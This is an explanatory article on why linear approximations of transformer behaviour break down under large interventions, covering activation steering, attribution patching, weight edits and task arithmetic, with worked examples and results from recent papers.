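# When linear approximations of neural network behaviour fail under large interventions

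## What it means to treat a network as linear

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix, adds a second vector called the bias, and passes the result through a simple curved function. The entries of the matrices and biases are the network's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and they vary with the input.

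Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j.

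An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to observe or control what the network does. Activation steering multiplies a fixed direction, the steering vector, by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at some layer to push behaviour towards a chosen trait or topic. Fact editing rewrites part of a weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning (further training on one task), then adds or subtracts the difference, called the task vector, to give or remove the skill. Weight interpolation uses a point on the straight line between two models' weights.

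All four take little compute and assume some version of the same rule, that doubling a change doubles its effect and that the effects of two changes add. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, list roughly linear effects as one of the usual assumptions of steering methods, and note that many methods also ignore interactions between components. Transformers contain many curved functions and multiplications, so the rule can only be an approximation.

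### The slope and what it leaves out

Let f be one number that comes out of the network, say a logit, and let a be the activation vector at the point of intervention. Change a by δ. Taylor's theorem gives

f(a + δ) = f(a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here g is the gradient, the slope of f in each coordinate of a. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as a changes. Φ contains all the higher-order terms. A first-order approximation keeps g·δ and drops the terms in H and Φ.

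Doubling δ doubles the slope term and quadruples the Hessian term. If K is the largest curvature on the straight line from a to a + δ, the error of the first-order approximation is at most ½K‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The error as a fraction of the effect therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to ‖δ‖. The same expansion holds for a change to the weights θ, with θ in place of a.

The theorem needs f to be smooth. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies it to replacing one activation with its value from another input, and requires that the second derivatives along the path change no faster than some finite rate L. The leftover Φ is then at most L‖δ‖³/6. GeLU, SiLU and softmax meet this requirement. So do normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream to a standard size, except where their input has no variance. ReLU does not meet it because it has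 a corner at zero. Smoothness guarantees that the slope is a good guide within some region, but does not determine how big that region is.

### Proportionality and additivity

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out towards 1 as its input grows. Its slope at zero is exactly 1, so the first-order approximation predicts that changing the input from zero to x changes the output by x, however large x is.

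| Push | Predicted change | Actual change | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.964 | 107% |

Proportionality means that scaling an intervention scales its effect by the same factor. It fails here because increasing a push from 0.1 to 1 multiplies its effect by only 7.6. Additivity means that the joint effect of several interventions is the sum of their separate effects. Two pushes of 0.5 have effects of 0.462 each, which sum to 0.924, but together they make a push of 1, which has an effect of 0.762. The difference of −0.162 is the interference, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not predict.

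With a single tanh, proportionality and additivity both fail because the curve bends, but either can fail without the other. If the output is tanh(x) + tanh(y), the effects of changing x and y add exactly, although neither effect is proportional to the change. If the output is x times y, starting from x = y = 1, raising either input alone has an exactly proportional effect. But raising both by 0.5 increases the output by 1.25, while the separate effects sum to 1.

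Products of this kind are common in transformers. Ernst and colleagues give a small example in which interventions of size δ₁ and δ₂ produce an extra term δ₁δ₂. They attribute such terms in real models to attention, which multiplies activations by one another, and to curved activation functions, which couple neurons in successive layers. They also measured the effects of interventions in Llama 3.2 (3B) as it translated English words into French, sampling from the 16 neurons that a first-order estimate ranked as most helpful. Pushing some of these neurons lowered the logit of the right answer, and for pairs of neurons the best result came from pushing the two by different amounts.

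Tests of one intervention at a time cannot detect interference, however many strengths they cover. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial system whose true effects are known in advance. Four of its 2,080 possible terms are non-zero, and some of those four appear only when two components change together. Models that contain only separate effects missed the joint terms, and extra measurements could not help because such models cannot represent joint effects.

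### How error grows with the number of changes

Suppose the change δ is really a sum of n smaller ones, δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ. The slope term splits neatly into n pieces. The Hessian term does not:

½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

The first sum has n terms, and each is the error that one change would cause alone. The second has n(n − 1)/2 cross terms, one for each pair of changes. To second order, the cross terms add up to the interference.

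If 100 changes of size 0.01 each have slope 1 and curvature 1, the first-order prediction of their combined effect is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The second-order errors from the individual changes add up to 100 × ½ × 0.0001 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the predicted effect. If the changes do not interact, that is the whole second-order error. If every pair reinforces each other as strongly as the curvature allows, the 4,950 cross terms add 0.0001 each, raising the total error to 0.5, or 50% of the predicted effect. Testing each change alone would give the same results in both cases.

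In an intermediate case, the cross terms have random signs and largely cancel. Their sum is typically around 0.007, still under 1% of the effect. In general, for n changes of size ε, with slope s and curvature c, the relative error is cε/(2s) if the changes don't interact. If they fully reinforce each other, it is ncε/(2s), which grows with the number of changes.

The effects of separate interventions sometimes fail to add up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a task where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Some attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing the right name, and backup heads take over when those fail. Switching off eleven of these heads one at a time reduced the margin in favour of the right name by a total of 0.67, while switching them all off at once reduced it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects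 added up to roughly the combined effect. Removing a head is a large change that a second-order formula may not describe well, but the difference between the two sets is what the cross terms would lead one to expect.

For two changes the interference has an exact expression that needs no approximation. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, write it for two weight changes u and v and a loss L (a number that is lower when the model does better):

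I(u, v) = L(θ + u + v) − L(θ + u) − L(θ + v) + L(θ)

For a smooth loss, this equals the average of uᵀHv over the parallelogram that u and v span, so it is at most K‖u‖‖v‖. Two changes at right angles can still interfere, contrary to a common intuition about combining models, because uᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, can be nonzero even when uᵀv = 0.

Zero interference does not make a combination safe either. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample with two skills, scored x − 2y and y − 2x. One specialist model moves x up by ε and gains ε on its own skill, and the other does the same with y. The moves are at right angles and the scores are linear, but adding the two moves leaves both scores ε below where they began. Side effects, meaning changes in behaviour that nobody intended, add up just as benefits do, and here each move lowers the other skill's score by 2ε.

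### Why small interventions look free

Training a language model adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would reduce the loss further. A weight change Δ therefore has no first-order effect on the loss and raises it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The behaviour that the intervention targets is normally far from its own optimum, so the weight change does have a first-order effect on that behaviour.

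A change of size t has benefit bt and does damage ½ct², where b is the slope of the benefit and c is the curvature of the loss. With b = c = 1, a change of size 0.1 has a benefit of 0.1 and does damage of 0.005, a ratio of twenty to one. At size 1 the ratio is two to one, and at size 2 the benefit and damage are equal. In practice benefit and damage have different units, so only the trend applies, not the exact ratios. Someone who tested the intervention only at low strength would conclude that it does almost no damage.

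Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, drop the slope term for this reason when they estimate how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, make the same approximation and then test it. They fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on computer code and compared the measured loss on the original training data with the quadratic prediction. The two agreed closely when fine-tuning took small steps. With larger steps the prediction was less accurate, usually because it was too high, and it was also less accurate for models with longer pretraining. For large updates, the quadratic prediction therefore seems to be closer to an upper bound than to an accurate estimate. In a separate comparison, Watts and colleagues pretrained models with an optimiser that favours flat regions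 of the loss. After the models were fine-tuned to the same performance on code, the original loss had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training, which fits the idea that curvature determines how much the loss rises.

The argument applies only to the loss averaged over the training distribution. That average can have zero slope while the losses on individual prompts have steep slopes that cancel, so a tiny change may raise the loss on one prompt and lower it on another, in proportion to the size of the change. Nothing in pretraining flattens the slope of a benchmark score or a refusal rate.

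The change must also be one that the trained parameters could have made. Edits to trained weights qualify. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to changing a bias, so steering this way qualifies if the model has a trained bias at that point. Many recent models, including Llama, have no such bias, so training could not directly bring that slope to zero. Steering only some of the tokens doesn't qualify either. Real training runs also stop when the budget runs out, leaving slopes that are small but not zero. If the remaining slope is s, the linear part of the damage is larger than the quadratic part for all changes smaller than 2s/c.

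*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects in Gemma-2 models generally grew as steering became more effective, but that some weak interventions improved scores unrelated to the target. If those gains are more than noise, the unsteered model was not at an optimum for those scores, and even a small intervention in the opposite direction would presumably have lowered them.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives the same pattern without assuming anything about a trained optimum. It assumes that on questions unrelated to the target, a steering vector adds random noise to the logits of the likely answers. Increases and decreases in the wrong answers' logits cancel to first order, but the exponential in softmax magnifies the increases more. The wrong answers therefore gain probability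 on balance, by an amount that grows with the square of the steering strength, while the targeted behaviour improves linearly over a limited range. Because the derivation relies on the noise being random, it fails for any skill that the steering vector pushes in a consistent direction.

### Three claims that share one word

People who call networks linear may mean that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, that outputs respond linearly to a change, or that a single layer is linear in its weights. They often cite evidence for one of these claims as support for another.

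The claim about concepts is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model is little evidence that the same will hold for another. Lee and colleagues also separate the claim that a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the similar point that, for images, a flat boundary may separate two classes perfectly even though no consistent direction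 leads from one class to the other.

Even if a concept is a direction and adding the vector changes that concept, how much the output changes per unit of strength depends on the rest of the network, which lies in between. It also depends on which output is measured. For example, if two tokens have equal logits and there are no other candidates, raising one logit by 1 raises that token's probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it by 1 again raises the probability only to 88%. The effect of this intervention is proportional to its strength in logits but not in probabilities.

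For a single layer, the claim of linearity is exact rather than approximate. The linear part of the layer computes h' = Wh + b from its input h. If h is fixed, doubling the change to W exactly doubles the change in h', however large the change is. Fact editing relies on this property, which holds only within a single layer. Editing two successive matrices adds a term ΔW₂ΔW₁h to the output that neither edit produces alone, even when there is no nonlinear function between them.

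### A common form for steering and weight edits

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put activation and weight changes into one formula:

h' = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The intervention shifts the layer's output by m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb, where m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each part. Steering is the case ΔW = 0, which changes only the bias and so gives every input the same shift. A weight edit shifts the output by ΔWh, which depends on the input h. The simplest kind has ΔW = ukᵀ for vectors u and k. Its shift is u multiplied by the dot product of k and h, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on how closely the input matches k. The edit has no effect on the output when h is at right angles to k.

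Task vectors and interpolation apply such changes to many layers at once. The changes in earlier layers shift a later layer's input by some Δh, so the shift in its output includes m₁ΔWΔh, which is a product of two changes and so another cross term.

The translation between weight changes and activation shifts is exact within one linear map but holds only to first order through a whole MLP. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expands the gated MLP of models such as Llama and Qwen, which has two input matrices and one output matrix, for a small shift in its input and for a small change in its weights. The two expansions match term by term, with WΔh in the input expansion where the weight expansion has ΔWh, except that the weight expansion has an extra term for the change to the output matrix. Steering after the MLP can reproduce that term, but steering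 before it cannot. Both expansions have remainders that grow with the square of the change, so a steering vector and a weight edit that match at low strength may not match at high strength.

Even at low strength, a fixed steering vector can imitate a weight edit only on inputs where ΔWh is about the same. On other inputs their side effects differ, because the vector shifts activations on unrelated text as far as on the text it is meant for, while the edit also affects inputs that resemble its target.

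## How well slopes predict the effect of changing an activation

To find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers often run it on two prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt might be "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, and the other the same sentence with a name changed. Activation patching replaces one activation a in the first run with its value a′ from the second, recomputes everything after it, and records the change in some output f, such as the difference between the logits of the two names:

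Δ = f(a′) − f(a)

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from the gradient g of f at a:

Δ̂ = g·(a′ − a)

This is the first-order approximation with δ = a′ − a. Since δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts, the researcher doesn't choose its size directly, and it may be large.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Researchers can check a sample of these estimates by running activation patching on the same components.

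### Early checks against real patches

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and real effects for the connections between components in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. These numbers don't quite support their suggestion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, because the low slope mostly reflects scatter. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, which makes that ratio roughly 1, so the estimates and the real effects were about equally spread out.

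For the worst outliers, the slope did overestimate the effect. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from a to a′, the output followed a concave curve, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. The slope at a was therefore too steep to predict the total change.

They also point out that the method fails completely when effects are measured by KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's predictions have moved. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. Every slope there is zero, which makes every estimated effect zero too, however large the real effects are.

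With other output measures, attribution patching still did well at recovering circuits, the sets of components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for a task. Averaged over three tasks, it did better than an automated search that ran real patches. Identifying the important components evidently requires much less accuracy than measuring their effects.

When attribution patching missed an important component, Kramár and colleagues often traced the error to attention. An attention head scores each token by the dot product of a query vector and that token's key vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If only one key changes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that key's score relative to the others.

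At s = 5, the head puts 99.3% of its attention on the token, and the slope is only 0.0066. If a patch lowers s to −5, the slope predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.07, but it falls by 0.99. Starting from s = 0, where the slope is 0.25, raising s by 5 gives a predicted rise of 1.25 and an actual rise of 0.49. On the same curve, the slope can greatly underestimate or overestimate the effect, depending on the starting point.

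The corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly after each change to a query or key and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, so the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This helps less for averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

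### Predicting the error from curvature

Recomputing the softmax only fixes errors that arise in the first step after the patch. Zhang and Wang use the expansion from the previous section, which covers everything between the patch and the output. The error is ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder that grows with the cube of δ. The full Hessian H would be far too large to compute, but the error term needs only the product Hδ, and a second backward pass provides it. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score:

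R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

A score near 0 means the estimate is accurate, as long as the cubic remainder is small. A score near 1 means the curvature term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it.

Adding ½δᵀHδ to the estimate gives a one-step correction. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts, recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the results. The error bound for each part is K³ times smaller than the one-step bound, and there are K parts, so the bound on the total error is K² times smaller.

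The table illustrates each correction using the sigmoid, giving the predicted change in attention weight when s falls from 5 to −5 and when s rises from 1 to 11.

| Method | From 5 to −5 | From 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.07 | +1.97 |
| One-step correction | −0.39 | −2.58 |
| Five-step correction | −0.99 | +0.22 |
| Actual change | −0.99 | +0.27 |

In the first case, R is 4.9, a clear warning, and the one-step correction recovers part of the missing effect. In the second case, the correction overshoots so far that it gets the sign wrong and is worse than no correction, because curvature at the starting point is a poor guide once the curve has flattened out.

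The same thing happens in real models. Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest real effects and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. The two tasks below are completing a sentence with the right name and completing a factual statement.

| Model | Task | Slope only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
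| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On Pythia-410M, one step overshoots. On the factual task, most of the error remains even with five steps. Integrated gradients averages the slope over points along the path and should approach the real effect as the number of points grows. With ten points on Gemma-2-2B, it did no better (40.6%). Either the output changes too abruptly along these paths for ten points to capture, or something besides curvature contributes to the error.

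One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names shows how an error can distort a circuit. Its real effect is 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marks the estimate as suspect but understates the real error, which is 3.4 times the estimate.

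The score is a useful but rough general filter. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half scored above a threshold of 0.3, but only 36% of the components above that threshold had errors that large.

### Where the curvature comes from

A cheaper correction would use only the curvature of the component being patched. Suppose z is the input to a neuron, φ is its activation function, and F is the rest of the network, so that the output is F(φ(z)). The second derivative of the output with respect to z is

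F″·(φ′)² + F′·φ″

Zhang and Wang tested a correction based on φ″ alone. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected estimate. The correction fails because the formula also includes F″, the curvature of the later layers, and F′, which measures how strongly the output depends on this neuron.

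Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network. For attention heads this must be right, because they patch each head's output, which comes after its softmax. For MLP neurons, their own measurements are evidence against it. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same real effect, but in Pythia-410M the estimate's median error was 35% before the function and 4% after it. If later layers caused most of the error, estimating from after the activation function would not reduce it so much. The neuron's own curvature probably matters, but only when multiplied by F′.

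Accuracy also depends on how much of the network a patch replaces. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, conjectured that it would do worse on whole layers or the whole residual stream because the changes are larger, and Kramár and colleagues repeat this conjecture. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4% for single attention heads and 45% for the residual stream.

### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

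Averaging slope-based estimates over many prompts can leave a consistent bias. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task.

The pattern also makes it possible to correct part of the error. On each prompt, Zhang and colleagues ran real patches on a representative sample of neurons and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they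 took the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

One correction for averages over many prompts adds each attention head's typical error, learned from calibration prompts, to the estimates on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models. On the name task, the same correction made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B 52% less accurate. Most of the measurements came from prompts where a head's estimated effect was large, and the errors there were apparently a poor guide to the average.

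Sometimes the estimates contain almost no information about the real effects, so correcting them would help little. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study changed the instruction and patched the output of the attention block in selected layers of the part that generates movements. The estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

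The largest discrepancies in π0.5 came from reversing directions in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right". In several layers the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive while the real effect was strongly negative. Leaving these cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the output with a squared error, which adds its own curvature. They used this measure for both models, so it cannot explain the difference alone, and the models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause. Evidently, the estimates need to be checked in each model, even if they agreed well with the real effects in another.

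### A controller that assumes linear layers

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about slopes in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They studied each layer's Jacobian at the position of the last token. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of all the layer's outputs with respect to all its inputs. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians at activations from different prompts and scored the similarity of each pair by comparing the output directions that the two Jacobians amplify most. A perfect match scores 1.

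For prompts on unrelated topics, the similarity between Jacobians reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The score does not measure which input directions produce the amplified outputs, so two Jacobians could score 1 even if they amplify different inputs, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that the slopes agree to within 20%.

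Skifstad and colleagues used this regularity to build a steering method called A-LQR, after the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. At each layer it adds the push

u = (β − v·z) K v

to the activation z of the last token. Here v is the steering direction, v·z is how far z already lies along it, and β is the target. The matrix K comes from a calculation that treats every layer as linear and minimises a weighted sum of two costs, the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the pushes. Skifstad and colleagues compute K once per layer, from the Jacobians at the average activation of some example prompts, and then use it on every prompt. That only makes sense if the Jacobians at other activations are similar.

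They also derive a bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned ones. If eₖ is the deviation at layer k and Aₖ is that layer's Jacobian, then

eₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ)eₖ + rₖ − εₖ

The term εₖ appears because the average activations at successive layers don't exactly follow the model's own computation. The remainder rₖ is what the linear model leaves out, and its size is at most ½Lₖ‖eₖ‖² for some constant Lₖ. Errors from earlier layers fade if Aₖ − Kₖ shrinks deviations and build up if it enlarges them. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviations stayed within the bound at every layer. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated Lₖ from the largest remainders in sampled runs of the same kind, so the test is weak evidence about much stronger interventions.

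On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.3% to 0.12% in Qwen-2.5-14B. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Fluency suffered more in some small models. Perplexity, which is higher when another model finds the text less predictable, rose from 9.0 to 12.3 in Gemma-2-2B and from 9.0 to 22.4 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

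Steering towards truthful answers had greater drawbacks. The table shows results for four of the seven models tested. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
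| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Larger gains mostly went with larger losses on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues tuned the method for truthfulness without looking at MMLU, so a different setting might have produced a smaller gain and a smaller loss.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from the linear model, because A-LQR also measures the activation at every layer and adjusts its push, and such feedback can make up for a crude model. A simpler controller with the same target and feedback but no Jacobians nearly matched A-LQR on truthfulness in Llama-3-8B (63.0 against 63.6) but scored well below it in Qwen-2.5-14B (61.5 against 76.3). It also left 0.66% of Llama-3-8B's continuations toxic, compared with 0.12% for A-LQR. The Jacobians therefore seem to help, though feedback alone achieves a good deal.

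### Why similar slopes don't make a large replacement linear

The success of A-LQR and the errors of attribution patching are compatible. The real effect of a replacement depends on the slopes all along the straight line from a to a′:

f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ)·δ dt

Attribution patching uses only the slope at t = 0. Skifstad and colleagues compared slopes at separate activations from ordinary prompts, not along the lines between them. Such a comparison can miss changes in slope between the activations. In the attention example, the slopes at s = 5 and s = −5 are equal, but the real change between them is 15 times what that slope predicts, because nearly all of it happens in the steep part in between. In a full network, the points in between may also lie outside the usual activation region (the part of activation space that ordinary inputs reach), where the response can follow a different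 pattern.

Depth makes the problem worse. The Jacobian comparison covers one layer at a time, while attribution patching uses the slope through all the layers after the patch. If a patch changed the slope of each of 26 layers by 3% in the same direction, the overall slope would change by a factor of 1.03²⁶, or about 2.2. Zhang and Wang's measurements in GPT-2 are consistent with this. The median rate at which the curvature changes along the path fell steadily from 0.065 for patches in the first layer to 0.0001 for patches in the last, which has the least network after it. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so depth is not the whole explanation.

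A-LQR also avoids predicting the whole effect at once. It plans with approximate slopes but adjusts each push to the activation the model has actually reached. The multi-step correction to attribution patching has a similar advantage because it takes new slopes along the way. In most of Zhang and Wang's tests, five slopes gave a much better estimate than one.

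## How behaviour responds as steering gets stronger

Unlike A-LQR, most steering methods add the same vector, at the same strength, whatever the prompt. To build the vector, researchers usually collect some texts that show a trait and some that don't, run both sets through the model, and average the activations at one layer over each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

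v = μ₊ − μ₋

During generation, the activation h at that layer becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. At α = 1, steering moves every activation by the full distance between the two averages.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, computed a steering vector from two sets of texts. For one set, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts expressing a concept such as joy. For the other, they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model being steered wrote from an empty prompt. They then added the vector at every position of a new prompt. A common variant, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs that each contain the same question with two opposed answers. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

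### Straight logits, curved probabilities

Suppose a model has only three possible output tokens, and steering with strength a gives them logits of 4, 2 + a and 2a. The token probabilities change nonlinearly with a even though the logits are linear in a.

| Strength | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
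| 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

As steering gets stronger, the middle token's logit keeps rising, but its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.33 and then falls to 0.05 because the last token's logit rises twice as fast. The network responds linearly throughout, but someone who looked only at the middle token's probability might conclude that the effect of steering reverses above strength 2.

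Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, avoid this distortion because the softmax denominator cancels. The log-odds of the middle token over the first are a − 2 at every strength. A curve in the log-odds of two tokens is therefore evidence against linearity, but probabilities can curve even when the logits change linearly.

Real models can come close to straight log-odds over a limited range. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They steered it towards the persona and also put examples of persona-like answers in the prompt. Their model of the result is

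log-odds of a persona-like answer = am + b + γN^(1−c)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and γ are constants fitted to the data. Steering and examples therefore add on the log-odds scale. On strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones.

When log-odds rise linearly with steering strength, probability follows an S-shaped curve. If the log-odds start at −4 and rise by 2 per unit of strength, the probability is 2% at strength 0, then 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% at strengths 1 to 4. Each step has the most effect near 50% and little effect near 0% or 100%, so a small increase in strength can change the behaviour abruptly if the prompt has already brought the model close to even odds.

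The fit is good partly because Bigelow and colleagues included only the range of strengths where the behaviour changed steadily in one direction. That range was −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others, and they report that the relation fails at larger strengths. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

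### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the whole response curve for a simplified language model. Each context has its own embedding, steering adds αv to that embedding, and a single matrix turns the result into logits. There is no nonlinear step between the intervention and the logits. They also assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

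The data are simplified too. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all other contexts. Real concepts overlap and rarely correspond to fixed lists of words, so for real models the results are only predictions to test.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

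p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

Differentiating the formula shows why most tokens rise and then fall:

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄(α)

M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at strength α. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The probabilities of those tokens rise throughout, those of the tokens with the lowest M fall throughout, and each of the others has exactly one peak. In the three-token example, the values of M are 0, 1 and 2, and the middle token's probability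 peaks at strength 2, where the average reaches 1.

Tokens with a higher M reach their peak probability at a greater steering strength, so tokens of the target concept are still becoming more likely when the others have begun to decline. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that there is a useful intermediate range of strengths, where the target tokens are likely but the probability is not yet all concentrated on a few of them. Where each token peaks also depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength can differ from prompt to prompt.

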